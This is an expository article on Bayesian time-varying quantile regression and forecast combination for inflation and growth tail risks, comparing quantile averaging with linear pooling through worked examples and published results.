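# Time-varying quantile model averaging in macroeconomic forecasting

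## Quantile forecasts and the reasons for combining them

Time-varying quantile model averaging is a family of statistical methods for forecasting the risks around an economic variable such as inflation or output growth. A quantile forecast gives the value that the outcome will fall below with a stated probability, whereas an ordinary forecast gives one central number. If the 10% quantile of next year's inflation is 1%, there is a one-in-ten chance of inflation below 1%. The forecaster takes a weighted average of quantile forecasts from several models, and the weights change over time as some models start to predict better and others worse. Most of these methods are Bayesian, which means the forecaster starts with prior probabilities for the models and their coefficients and revises them as data come in.

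The stated probability is the quantile level, written τ. If F(x) is the probability that the outcome is x or lower, the quantile at level τ is the smallest x for which F(x) reaches τ. In forecasting, F depends on what the forecaster knows at the time, such as last quarter's inflation and the unemployment rate, so the forecast is of a *conditional* quantile, which changes with those predictors. The New York Fed's *Outlook-at-Risk* provides monthly estimates of such quantiles for US GDP growth, unemployment and inflation. In November 2019, its 10% quantile for average GDP growth over the following four quarters was −0.1%, which means the estimated chance of growth that low or lower was 10%.

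### Why a central bank looks at the tails

The tails of the distribution of future inflation add information to the mean because the distribution changes shape over time, so its quantiles do not all move together. *Inflation at Risk* (López-Salido and Loria, 2021) shows that during the financial crisis of 2008, US inflation fell only modestly on average, but the risk of very low inflation rose a good deal. A forecaster who watched only the mean would have missed this rise, most of which López-Salido and Loria attribute to credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay over safe ones. Their paper opens with Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, recalling how the euro area's debt crisis had grown from "a tail risk for inflation into a material threat to price stability".

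The same worry can apply to the upper tail. In May 2026 John Williams, president of the New York Fed, expected inflation of 3% that year and a return to the 2% target in 2027, but warned of "plausible" bad scenarios for energy, according to investingLive's *New York Fed President John Williams spoke before the Cynosure Group Spring* (2026). A central forecast of 3% is compatible with a 95% quantile of either 4% or 7%, and a central bank might well set interest rates differently in the two cases.

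Which tail matters depends on the variable. For output growth it is usually the lower tail, which contains recessions. For inflation, *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026) reports the upper tail, though after 2008 many central banks worried more about the lower one. A quantile can mark where the worst 5% of outcomes begin, but it doesn't measure how bad they get beyond that point.

### The loss that a quantile minimises

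Forecasters need a way to score a quantile forecast against the single outcome that later arrives. The standard penalty is the quantile loss,

ρ(u) = u(τ − 1{u < 0}),

where u is the outcome minus the forecast and 1{u < 0} equals one if the outcome fell below the forecast and zero otherwise. Take τ = 0.10 and a forecast of 1% inflation. If inflation turns out at 3%, then u = 2 and the loss is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. If it turns out at −1%, then u = −2 and the loss is −2 × (0.10 − 1) = 1.80. The two misses are equally large, yet the one on the low side costs nine times as much.

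That lopsidedness is what makes the 10% quantile the best forecast. Suppose the forecaster raises the forecast q by a tiny amount. Whenever the outcome lies below q, which happens with probability F(q), the miss grows and the loss rises at the rate 1 − τ. Whenever the outcome lies above q, the miss shrinks and the loss falls at the rate τ. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate

(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

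This is negative when F(q) is less than τ, so raising the forecast reduces the expected loss, and positive when F(q) exceeds τ, so raising the forecast increases it. The expected loss is lowest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the quantile. At τ = 0.10, outcomes fall above the quantile nine times as often as below it, but each unit of error is penalized nine times as heavily when the outcome falls below, so the two effects balance exactly.

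In his textbook *Quantile Regression*, Koenker applies the same result to decision making. If an underestimate does three times as much harm per unit of error as an overestimate, the best single number to plan on is the 75% quantile. By the same arithmetic, a central bank for which underestimating inflation is nineteen times as harmful should plan on the 95% quantile. Actual harm is rarely proportional to the error, but the example explains why someone might rationally care more about a tail quantile than about the mean.

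### Quantile regression

One could find the 10% quantile of past inflation by sorting the figures and counting up from the bottom. Sorting, however, leaves no room for predictors. Minimising a loss does, and this is the step that Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, took. They replaced the single number q by a linear function of predictors, so that the forecast quantile is

q = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)x₁ + β₂(τ)x₂ + …,

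and chose the coefficients that make the sum of quantile losses over the sample as small as possible. At τ = 0.50 the penalty is symmetric, and the method reduces to fitting a line by absolute errors. That special case is older than least squares: in the mid-eighteenth century Boscovich used a version of it on five measurements of the shape of the Earth.

The method does not assume that errors follow a normal or any other particular distribution. The Bayesian version does need a distribution, and uses the asymmetric Laplace, whose log density is minus the quantile loss up to constants. Macroeconomists value the method mainly because it has a separate set of coefficients β(τ) for each quantile level τ, so a predictor may matter in one tail and hardly at all in the other.

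In US data from 2000 to 2019, for example, López-Salido and Loria found that a wider credit spread lowered the 10% quantile of inflation more than the median, and they rejected equal effects at the 1% level. Import prices mainly affected the upper quantile. Past inflation also has an uneven effect. Bernardi, Casarin and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian dynamic quantile model averaging*, summed the coefficients on lagged US inflation in an ordinary quantile regression and got about 0.24 at τ = 0.10 and 0.61 at τ = 0.90. So if inflation is one point higher at every lag, the upper quantile rises by about 0.6 points and the lower one by about a quarter of a point. High inflation thus goes with a wider range of possible inflation, mostly on the upside. A regression for the mean cannot represent this because it has a single set of coefficients.

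### Nobody knows the right predictors

Economic theory suggests many variables that might predict inflation but does not settle which belong in the equation. Ten candidates, each either included or excluded, give 1,024 possible models. *Quantile forecasts of inflation under model uncertainty* (Korobilis, 2015) uses 32 candidates for monthly US inflation, which give more than four billion. The predictors favoured by its procedure differed across quantiles, so forecasters have to choose predictors separately at each quantile level τ.

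Including every available predictor can make quantile forecasts worse. Korobilis scored quantile regressions by the average density their forecasts gave to the inflation figures that followed, so a higher score is better. One month ahead, a model with only two lags of inflation scored 0.124, adding all 32 predictors lowered the score to 0.113, and a Bayesian average over the possible models scored 0.143. The model with all the predictors also scored lower than the two-lag model at three, six and twelve months.

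This problem is worse for tail forecasts than for forecasts of the mean because so few observations lie in the tails. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in *Specification Choices in Quantile Regression for Empirical Macroeconomics*, cite a rule of thumb that standard quantile regression becomes doubtful when τT/k, the expected number of observations in the tail per predictor, is no more than 15 to 20. At τ = 0.05, forty years of quarterly data contain about eight tail observations, so with three predictors the ratio is 2.7. Carriero and colleagues tried a correction designed for small tail samples, but it barely changed the forecasts. Shrinkage, meaning any technique that holds noisy coefficients back from extreme values, did help, and they count averaging forecasts from several small models as one form of it.

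### The right predictors change

The best forecasting equation for 1985 would have worked less well in 2010. When López-Salido and Loria split their US sample at the year 2000, the coefficients changed considerably. After 2000, past inflation lost its influence, long-run inflation expectations became more influential, and the effect of import prices on the upper quantile weakened. However, the later sample has only 77 quarters, with about eight outcomes below the 10% quantile, so by the rule of thumb above, its tail coefficients are imprecise.

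Bernardi and colleagues let the coefficients and the choice of predictors vary from quarter to quarter. An ordinary quantile regression over their whole sample would have led them to discard the money supply at every quantile level, but in the time-varying model it mattered at and below the median, most strongly around the financial crisis. The unemployment rate looked relevant to low inflation in the full-sample regression but dropped out of the time-varying model. Energy prices mattered more after Russia's invasion of Ukraine than during the financial crisis.

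A procedure that puts extra weight on recent data will produce shifting estimates even in a stable economy, because it works from fewer observations. Carriero and colleagues found some instability over time in their comparison of methods, but the ranking of the methods stayed roughly the same. The relationships do seem to change, but how much a forecaster gains by adjusting for the changes is much less settled.

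### Weights and model probabilities

Forecast combination addresses both problems. The forecaster keeps several models and gives each a weight, which is its share in the final forecast. Suppose one model's forecast for the 90% quantile of inflation is 3.4% and another's is 4.2%. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the combined forecast is 0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 4.2 = 3.6%. Averaging protects against the failure of any single model and tends to cancel errors that the models do not share.

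The best weights can differ between the tails. *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (2026) combined a model built for quantiles with one built around changing volatility. For the 10% quantile of the oil price, the best weight on the quantile model was 100% at seven of twelve forecast horizons and more than half at the rest. For the 90% quantile, mixtures did best. These weights minimise the observed scores, so a forecaster could not have known them in advance, but the difference between the tails is a reason to set weights separately for each quantile level.

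The classic Bayesian method, called Bayesian model averaging, weights each model's forecast by the model's posterior probability, which is the probability that the model is the right one given all the data so far. After each new outcome, the method multiplies each model's old probability by the density that its forecast placed on that outcome, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. For example, if two models start at one half each and the new inflation figure was twice as likely under model A as under model B, their probabilities become two thirds and one third.

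This rule gives old evidence as much weight as new evidence, so it adapts slowly when the better model changes. Suppose that A's predictive density at the outcome is 10% higher than B's every quarter for twenty years. The odds in A's favour grow to 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,000 to 1. If the economy then changes and B becomes the better model by the same margin, the odds take another twenty years to return to even, and for most of that time the combined forecast is in effect the forecast of the wrong model. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, name this slowness as one of two weaknesses. The other is that the method is optimal only if the true model is among the candidates, which nobody believes to be the case in macroeconomics. Time-varying weights are meant to reduce the slowness, usually by giving old evidence less weight.

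### The choices a forecaster makes

To build a combined quantile forecast, a forecaster first chooses the component models. These may be quantile regressions with different predictors, whose coefficients may drift over time, or volatility models from which quantiles can be derived.

The forecaster can average the models' quantiles at the same τ, as in the 3.6% example, or average the probabilities they assign to the same value of inflation. The two methods generally give forecast distributions with different tails.

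Model weights can be equal, based on posterior probabilities with or without discounting the past, or based on each model's recent quantile losses. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats the models' forecasts as predictors in a further quantile regression, in which weights can be negative.

Finally, the forecaster has to evaluate the result. Average quantile loss measures accuracy at one τ, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up this loss across all values of τ. Coverage is a more basic check. Over a long run of forecasts, about 5% of outcomes should fall below the 5% quantile. Good weights do not guarantee this, so Wu and Griffin correct the combined forecast after averaging.

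## Quantile regressions whose coefficients change over time

The component models in a time-varying quantile average are usually quantile regressions with drifting coefficients. When López-Salido and Loria split their sample at the year 2000, they in effect allowed the coefficients to change once, at a date they picked themselves. A time-varying parameter quantile regression allows a change every quarter. For an outcome yₜ, predictors xₜ and a fixed quantile level τ, the model is

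yₜ = xₜ′βₜ + εₜ,

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + vₜ, vₜ ~ N(0, V).

The first equation is a quantile regression, so xₜ′βₜ is the quantile at level τ and the error εₜ falls below zero with probability τ. The second makes the coefficients follow a random walk, so the best guess of this quarter's coefficients is last quarter's. Together the equations form a state-space model, in which the coefficients are a hidden state inferred from the outcomes. If the covariance matrix V is zero, the coefficients never move and the model is the ordinary quantile regression of Bassett and Koenker. A larger V lets them drift faster. Both βₜ and V depend on τ, so the forecaster fits a separate model at each quantile level.

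### An error distribution made from the quantile loss

The Bayesian version needs an error distribution because Bayes' rule combines the prior with a likelihood. In 2001 Yu and Moyeed proposed the asymmetric Laplace, with density

p(ε) = [τ(1 − τ)/σ] exp(−ρ(ε)/σ),

where ρ is the quantile loss and σ is a positive scale. The log likelihood of T outcomes is then

T log[τ(1 − τ)/σ] − (1/σ) Σ ρ(yₜ − xₜ′βₜ).

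The coefficients enter the likelihood only through the negative of the summed quantile losses, so the coefficients that maximise the likelihood also minimise the total loss. With fixed coefficients and a flat prior, the posterior peaks at Bassett and Koenker's estimate. The density also assigns probability τ to negative errors, as required for the τ-th quantile.

### Making the errors normal again

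The standard tool for drifting coefficients is the Kalman filter, a set of formulas that update the estimated coefficients after each new outcome. It needs normal errors, and the asymmetric Laplace density has a kink at zero. Kozumi and Kobayashi found a way round this in 2011. They wrote the error as

εₜ = λzₜ + √(δσzₜ) uₜ, with λ = (1 − 2τ)/(τ(1 − τ)) and δ = 2/(τ(1 − τ)),

where uₜ is a standard normal variable and zₜ is an exponential variable with mean σ. At τ = 0.10, λ is 0.8/0.09 = 8.9 and δ is 2/0.09 = 22.2. The representation is exact: averaging over zₜ gives back the asymmetric Laplace. Once zₜ is known, though, the error is normal with mean λzₜ and variance δσzₜ, and the Kalman filter applies.

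A small example shows that the filter preserves the asymmetry of the quantile loss. Suppose the model has only an intercept, which is the 10% quantile of inflation. The current estimate is 1% with a variance of 0.05, and σ is 0.1. Inflation turns out to be 3%, and zₜ is 0.18, a typical value for a miss of two points. Given zₜ, expected inflation is 1 + 8.9 × 0.18 = 2.6%, with a noise variance of 22.2 × 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.4. The filter moves the estimate by 0.05/(0.05 + 0.4), or one ninth, of the 0.4-point surprise, so the quantile rises to 1.04%. If inflation had instead been −1%, also two points from the estimate, the surprise would have been −3.6 points and the quantile would have fallen to 0.6%. The downward step is nine times the upward one, the same ratio as the penalties in the quantile loss.

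The forecaster cannot observe zₜ, so she uses Gibbs sampling, a simulation method that draws each unknown in turn from its distribution given the current values of all the others. *Dynamic quantile linear models* (Gonçalves, Migon and Bastos, 2017) sets out the steps. The sampler draws σ, every zₜ and the drift covariance given the coefficients. It then uses those draws to run the Kalman filter forward through the sample and draw the coefficients backward, from the last quarter to the first. Large errors tend to produce large draws of zₜ and therefore a large noise variance, which limits how much extreme outcomes move the estimates.

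Running these rounds takes a lot of computation. Pfarrhofer (2021), in *Modeling tail risks of inflation using unobserved component quantile regressions*, ran 12,000 of them, discarded the first 3,000 and kept every third one after that. The forecasting exercise repeats this for 19 quantile levels each time another quarter of data arrives.

### Three ways to restrain the drift

The coefficients in any quarter equal those in the first quarter of the sample plus all the changes since. *The time-varying evolution of inflation risks* (Korobilis, Landau and colleagues, 2021) uses this to rewrite the model as one large regression, in which each change in each coefficient is a separate unknown. With an intercept, two lags of inflation and one other predictor, there are 480 unknowns to estimate from 120 quarters of data at each quantile level. Without something to keep most of the changes small,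 the model could fit every past outcome and would forecast badly.

One option is to estimate V along with the other parameters. Gonçalves and colleagues give it an inverse Wishart prior, a standard choice for covariance matrices, and Pfarrhofer tries the one-coefficient equivalent, the inverse gamma. The data then help determine how fast the coefficients drift. In Pfarrhofer's version, though, the variance is the same in every quarter, whether in a calm decade or in the year of a policy change.

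A discount factor avoids estimating V at all. The forecaster picks a number d between 0 and 1, and before each new outcome divides the covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients by d. This is the same as setting

Vₜ = [(1 − d)/d] Cₜ₋₁,

where Cₜ₋₁ is the covariance after the previous outcome. At d = 0.95 the variances grow by about 5% a quarter, and an observation from five years ago has 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the weight of a new one. The effective memory is about 1/(1 − d) = 20 quarters. For the 10% quantile this is worrying, because twenty quarters contain about two outcomes in the lower tail. Even d = 0.99 gives only about ten, fewer than the 15 to 20 per predictor in the rule of thumb that Carriero and colleagues cite.

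In return, the discount factor speeds up estimation. Gonçalves and colleagues combine it with a normal approximation for the logarithm of the mixing variable, so that closed formulas replace the sampling. As each outcome arrives, these formulas also give the density that the model had assigned to it, and dynamic model averaging computes its weights from such densities. They tested their dynamic quantile linear model on British gas consumption, the flow of the Nile and tuberculosis in Rio de Janeiro, so their paper provides no evidence on macroeconomic forecasts. Kobayashi and colleagues use a model of the same type to combine forecasts.

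The third approach is a shrinkage prior. Korobilis and colleagues use the horseshoe prior, under which each change in a coefficient is normal with mean zero. Its standard deviation is the product of two factors, one common to all changes and one specific to that coefficient and quarter. Both factors have half-Cauchy priors, which put a lot of probability near zero but have very long tails. Most changes are therefore close to zero, while a few can be large. The forecaster doesn't have to choose any tuning constants.

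Pfarrhofer also tries a dynamic horseshoe prior, in which the amount of shrinkage persists, so that a quarter with a large change is more likely to be followed by another. For the median of UK inflation, the estimates from this prior drop sharply around 1980 and 1992 and barely move between 1981 and 1990 or after 1995. This seems a plausible history of British inflation, but the three priors Pfarrhofer compared produced similarly accurate forecasts, though the dynamic horseshoe was the most consistent across horizons and economies. For US forecasts twelve quarters ahead, with a scale that changes over time, the CRPS relative to the benchmark was 0.93 with both the dynamic horseshoe and the plain inverse gamma, and 0.95 with the static horseshoe.

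### Euro-area core inflation

Korobilis and colleagues forecast euro-area inflation excluding energy and food, using quarterly data from 1990 to 2019. They estimated each model on the first half of the sample, forecast four and twelve quarters ahead, then added a quarter and repeated. Of their 160 models, 152 contained one of 19 financial indicators, such as bank loans, the money supply or credit spreads. They left out forecast combinations to see what each indicator contributed.

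Their regressions link inflation directly to predictors dated four or twelve quarters earlier. A model for the mean could instead forecast one quarter ahead and feed the result back in, but *Time-Varying Quantile VAR Models* (2026) points out that applying the one-quarter 10% quantile four times does not give the 10% quantile a year ahead. When coefficients drift, the direct approach leaves the estimates always somewhat out of date, because for a twelve-quarter forecast the newest outcome available for estimation is paired with predictors from three years ago.

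The table gives average quantile losses divided by those of a simple benchmark, a fixed-coefficient regression for the mean on two lags of inflation. Values below one are improvements on the benchmark. Rows for models with an indicator give the average over all 19 indicators.

| Model | 5% quantile, 4 quarters | 95% quantile, 4 quarters | 5% quantile, 12 quarters | 95% quantile, 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
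| Quantile regression, fixed coefficients, one indicator | 1.440 | 0.921 | 2.161 | 0.892 |
| Quantile regression, drifting coefficients, one indicator | 1.023 | 0.843 | 1.163 | 0.895 |
| Quantile regression, drifting coefficients, no indicator | 0.988 | 0.839 | 1.144 | 0.852 |
| Mean regression, drifting coefficients and changing volatility, no indicator | 1.496 | 0.896 | 2.423 | 0.752 |

Letting the coefficients drift helped most in the lower tail, where it cut the loss of the four-quarter forecast by 29%. Most of that gain made up for the poor performance of the fixed-coefficient quantile regression, which was 44% worse than the benchmark. With drift, the regression was about as good as the benchmark. Twelve quarters ahead, none of the groups of models beat the benchmark at the 5% quantile, and drift made no difference at the 95% quantile to the regressions with an indicator. In regressions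 based on the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to slack in the economy, drift sometimes made the forecasts worse. Without a financial indicator, it raised the relative loss at the 95% quantile twelve quarters ahead from 0.782 to 0.959.

Some individual models did far better than these averages. A drifting regression with bank loans to the private sector had a relative loss of 0.767 for the 95% quantile four quarters ahead, and a drifting Phillips curve with household loans reached 0.635 at twelve. Each ranked first or second among the 160 models for its quantile and horizon, and nobody could have known that before the results were in. The test period is also short. About sixty quarters remain for scoring, and in sixty quarters one expects three outcomes below a correct 5% quantile. (The paper's printed formula for the score also leaves out τ. This is probably a misprint, but taken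 literally it would penalise only breaches.)

### Whether the scale should change too

The models above keep σ constant over time at each quantile level. Forecasters routinely let the error variance change over time in models for the mean (stochastic volatility), and adding this to a quantile regression takes little extra programming. Korobilis and colleagues found that doing so consistently worsened the fit and the forecasts. They attribute this to the short euro-area sample. A quantile regression can already widen or narrow the distribution by changing the distance between its upper and lower quantiles, so a changing scale at all 19 levels is a lot to estimate from about 120 observations.

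Pfarrhofer got a different answer with a simpler model, which has no predictors, only a drifting intercept at each quantile level. Pfarrhofer applied it to total consumer price inflation in the US from 1948, the UK from 1960 and the euro area from 1990, all up to the end of 2020. The initial estimates used the first 50 quarters of each series. The benchmark was a hard-to-beat model in which the mean and volatility of inflation change over time. The next table shows the CRPS with extra weight on both tails, again relative to the benchmark, for the dynamic horseshoe prior.

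| Economy and scale | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, constant scale | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| US, changing scale | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| UK, constant scale | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| UK, changing scale | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Euro area, constant scale | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Euro area, changing scale | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

With a constant scale σ, the quantile model never beat the benchmark in these comparisons. With a time-varying scale, it was clearly worse a quarter ahead and clearly better three years ahead, except in the UK. Pfarrhofer's explanation is that a large σ reduces the influence of extreme outcomes, which makes the estimated quantiles smoother. Smooth quantiles react too slowly for forecasting the next quarter but suit longer horizons.

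Sample length cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both euro-area samples begin in 1990. A model with one drifting intercept leaves more information for estimating the scale than a model with four drifting coefficients, which may be why it worked. The two papers also forecast different inflation series. Pfarrhofer's own evidence is mixed, since the constant-scale versions usually did best by the log score, which rewards a forecast for the density it gave to the actual outcome.

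Neither paper establishes how much drifting coefficients can be expected to improve forecasts, and the uncertainty is large even for better-studied models. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) compares Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast the means of several variables jointly, with and without drifting coefficients and changing volatility. It estimates an improvement, but the 90% confidence band runs from an 18% gain to a 14.4% loss.

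Fitting each quantile level separately can also cause quantile crossing, where, say, the 10% quantile lies above the 15% one. Both inflation papers repair this afterwards by smoothing across neighbouring levels. Pfarrhofer found that the repair made almost no difference to accuracy.

### A likelihood that nobody believes

The asymmetric Laplace distribution has a long upper tail and a short lower one at τ = 0.05, and the reverse at τ = 0.95. A forecaster who fits both quantiles to an inflation series therefore assumes two incompatible distributions for the same data. The usual defence is that the distribution is only a device for making the likelihood peak at the right coefficients.

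Bayesian quantile regression estimates coefficients well even though the error distribution it assumes is wrong. With fixed coefficients, the posterior closes in on the true quantile coefficients as the sample grows, and *On posterior concentration rates for Bayesian quantile regression* (2018) gives conditions under which it does so at the usual rate. For drifting coefficients, Korobilis and colleagues simulated data with eight error distributions and compared their quantile model with a drifting regression that assumes normal errors. When the errors were normal, the normal model was more accurate, with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for the quantile model. When the error distribution had three peaks, the normal model's average error was 1.03 and the quantile model's was at most 0.09. However, the true slopes were the same at every quantile level, so the simulations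 did not test whether the method can find effects that exist only in a tail.

The posterior can have the wrong spread even in large samples. Suppose the model has only a fixed intercept, there are n independent outcomes, and their true density at the quantile is f. In large samples the posterior variance is σ/(nf), while the actual sampling variance of the estimate is τ(1 − τ)/(nf²). The two are equal only if σ = τ(1 − τ)/f, which holds when the data are asymmetric Laplace. For standard normal data and τ = 0.10, f is 0.175, and the best-fitting σ is also 0.175. The posterior variance is then about a third of the sampling variance, and the intervals are about 40% too narrow.

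Sriram (2015), in *A Sandwich Likelihood Correction for Bayesian Quantile Regression*, used simulations to measure how often posterior intervals contain the true coefficient. With 2,000 observations and σ fixed at 1, nominal 95% intervals did so between 57% and 100% of the time, depending on the design. Estimating σ narrowed the range to between 76% and 96%. Sriram's correction takes the posterior covariance from the simulation output, converts it by formula into the correct sampling covariance, then combines the prior with a normal likelihood that has this covariance. Coverage in the σ = 1 designs was then between 92% and 99%. The theory assumes independent observations and fixed coefficients, neither of which holds for quarterly inflation with drifting coefficients.

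Another remedy is to tune σ until the intervals have the right coverage. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) notes that the asymmetric Laplace posterior is the same as one built directly from the quantile loss, with 1/σ setting the weight of the data relative to the prior. *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015) used this approach for a median regression and obtained 95% coverage at every sample size tested.

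The asymmetric Laplace is hard to replace with a more realistic distribution. In *Robust Bayesian Quantile Regression*, Han, Kobayashi and Sugasawa (2026) study an alternative with much heavier tails, meant for data with extreme outliers. Its quantile at level τ is zero, as required, but they prove that the estimated intercept can still converge to the wrong value when the true errors follow some other distribution, and they have to correct it afterwards. The asymmetric Laplace avoids this problem because maximising its likelihood is the same as minimising quantile loss.

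Pfarrhofer replies that the objection does not matter for forecasting, since the forecasts and their scores use only a point estimate of each quantile. This is right with fixed coefficients and a flat prior, but only partly right with drifting coefficients, because σ then helps determine how far each outcome moves the estimate. In the earlier example, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the filter's response from one ninth of the surprise to about one seventeenth. The same effect makes Pfarrhofer's quantiles smoother when the scale changes over time. An arbitrary scale can therefore alter the forecasts, and it also affects the weights in any averaging method that compares models by their asymmetric Laplace likelihoods.

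## Averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities

Once the models have produced their forecasts and the forecaster has settled on weights, there are still two ways to take the average. Quantile averaging fixes a probability and averages the values. If Qₙ(τ) is model n's quantile at level τ and wₙ is its weight, the combined quantile is

Q(τ) = Σ wₙQₙ(τ).

The linear pool fixes a value and averages the probabilities. If Fₙ(y) is the probability that model n gives to an outcome of y or lower, the combined probability is

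F(y) = Σ wₙFₙ(y).

In both cases, the weights are non-negative and add up to one. On a graph with outcomes along the bottom and cumulative probabilities up the side, quantile averaging averages the distributions horizontally and the pool averages them vertically. Taylor and Meng (2023) use the terms "horizontal" and "vertical" in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*. The pool has no direct formula for its quantiles, so the forecaster has to search for the y at which F(y) reaches τ.

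Suppose model A's forecast of next year's growth is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, model B's is normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and each has a weight of one half. Their 5% quantiles are −1.64 and 2.36, which average to 0.36. The pool averages probabilities instead, and its 5% quantile is −1.28. Model A gives growth of −1.28 or lower a probability of 10% and model B gives it practically zero, so the average is 5%.

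| | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2.24 |
| 5% quantile | 0.36 | −1.28 |
| 95% quantile | 3.64 | 5.28 |
| Probability of negative growth | 2% | 25% |
| Probability of growth between 1 and 3 | 68% | 16% |

The quantile average is a normal distribution centred on 2, a growth rate to which neither model gave much probability. The pool has two peaks, near 0 and near 4. The recession risk is 2% under the quantile average and 25% under the pool, although both combine the same two forecasts with the same weights.

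The two operations also respond differently when the weights change. If model A's weight falls from 50% to 48%, the quantile average at the 5% level rises by 0.08 and the pool's 5% quantile by only 0.02. If the weight falls from 6% to 4%, the quantile average again rises by 0.08, but the pool's quantile rises from 0.91 to 1.75. Below a weight of 5%, model A contributes less than 5% of the pool's probability, so the pool's 5% quantile moves towards model B's forecast. A forecaster who updates weights every quarter could therefore see the pool's tail change a lot when the weights barely change.

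### Why the quantile average is narrower

Drawing a value from the pool amounts to picking model n with probability wₙ and then drawing from that model's forecast. Let model n have mean μₙ and variance σₙ², and let μ̄ = Σ wₙμₙ be the pool's mean. The expected square of the draw is Σ wₙ(σₙ² + μₙ²), and subtracting μ̄² leaves

variance of the pool = Σ wₙσₙ² + Σ wₙ(μₙ − μ̄)².

The first term is the average variance, and the second measures disagreement between the means. In the example they are 1 and 4, which add up to 5. Wu and Griffin point out that diversity among the models, usually the reason for combining them, also inflates the spread of the pool.

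A draw from the quantile average, by contrast, is the weighted average of all the models' quantiles at one randomly chosen probability. Each model's quantile at that random probability follows the model's own distribution, so the draw is a weighted sum of variables with standard deviations σₙ. The standard deviation of such a sum is at most Σ wₙσₙ, so the variance is at most (Σ wₙσₙ)², which is at most the average variance Σ wₙσₙ². Differences between the models' means add nothing to the variance. This reproduces the general result in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) that the two averages have the same mean and the quantile average has the lower variance.

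The quantile average can have a lower variance than the pool and still be wider at some levels. If both models have a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the quantile average is normal with standard deviation 2, and the pool's standard deviation is 2.24. The pool's 5% quantile is further from the centre, at −3.84 compared with −3.29, but its 25% quantile is closer, at −1.08 compared with −1.35. Which method is more cautious therefore depends on which quantile the forecaster cares about.

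The quantile average of normal forecasts is normal, and its mean and standard deviation are the averages of the models' means and standard deviations. Busetti (2014), in *Quantile aggregation of density forecasts*, traces the method to S. B. Vincent in 1912 and compares it with the linear pool and the logarithmic pool, which takes a weighted geometric average of the densities. In his simulations, the properties of quantile averaging fell between those of the two pools. In the last example, the quantile average's standard deviation also falls between those of the two pools, since the logarithmic pool's is 1.34.

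### When disagreement is risk

Whether the pool's extra width is desirable depends on why the models disagree. If one of the two growth models is right and the forecaster has no idea which, the pool is the correct distribution by the rules of probability. The quantile average understates the risk, and outcomes would fall below its 5% quantile 32% of the time. If instead model A is always two points too low and model B two points too high, the errors cancel and the quantile average is exactly correct. The pool is then too wide, and outcomes would fall below its 5% quantile only about once in 2,000 forecasts.

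Bayesian model averaging assumes the first situation, and its theory implies a linear pool with posterior probabilities as weights. Averaging quantiles with the same weights has no such derivation. It may still forecast well, but this has to be tested empirically.

A pool is too wide when the models are already calibrated. For any outcome y,

Σ wₙ(y − μₙ)² = (y − μ̄)² + Σ wₙ(μₙ − μ̄)².

If each model's predictive variance σₙ² is correct, the left side is on average Σ wₙσₙ² over many forecasts. The squared error of the combined mean is then on average the models' weighted average variance minus their disagreement. The pool's variance is the weighted average variance plus the disagreement, so it is too large by twice the disagreement.

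For example, let growth be the sum of three independent shocks, each with variance 1. One forecaster observes the first shock and another observes the second, and both issue correct normal forecasts with variance 2. The variance between their means is 0.5 on average, so an equally weighted pool has an average variance of 2.5. This is too wide, because the errors of the averaged mean have a variance of 1.5. The quantile average has a variance of 2, which is also too wide, but by less.

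If the stated error variances of models A and B were both correct, their forecasts could not regularly differ by four points, because the formula would give the combined forecast a negative error variance, 1 − 4 = −3. If the forecasts persistently differ by that much, at least one model is overconfident, and some extra width is welcome. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) make the same point in general terms in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. They credit Hora (2004) with proving that a pool of two different calibrated density forecasts is never calibrated, and they suggest that the added spread helps explain why pools do well when the component forecasts are too narrow. A forecaster can also pool first and correct the width afterwards.

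So the rule of thumb would be to average the probabilities of overconfident models and the quantiles of calibrated or overly cautious ones. The macroeconomic evidence is more favorable to quantile averaging than this rule implies. Lichtendahl and colleagues used growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which US forecasters state probabilities for ranges of outcomes. The quantile average did better when the probability average was too wide, as expected, but also when it was too narrow. They suggest that the shape of the quantile average may compensate for its lower variance. Busetti found that the methods differed most when the individual forecasts were biased, and that quantile averaging then seemed preferable overall. Both studies started from complete distributions, which a set of quantile regressions does not provide.

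Outside macroeconomics the results are mixed. Taylor and Meng cite some studies of electricity prices that favour the pool, others that favour quantile averaging, and several sets of expert judgements for which the pool was noticeably more accurate. Yu, Taylor and Meng's *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* compares the two methods on forecasts of weekly Covid deaths for the United States as a whole, the fifty states and Washington, D.C. The pool's 95% intervals were 706 deaths wide on average, against 377 for the quantile average. Quantile averaging improved the score by 12% for the national series but made it about 4.5% worse on average across all 52 series. The pool was more accurate for quantiles between about 40% and 80%, and quantile averaging was more accurate in the upper tail. The paper's own method, which shifts gradually between the two along the distribution, beat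 the pool by 4%. These results need not hold for inflation, but they suggest that the better method can depend on the quantile level.

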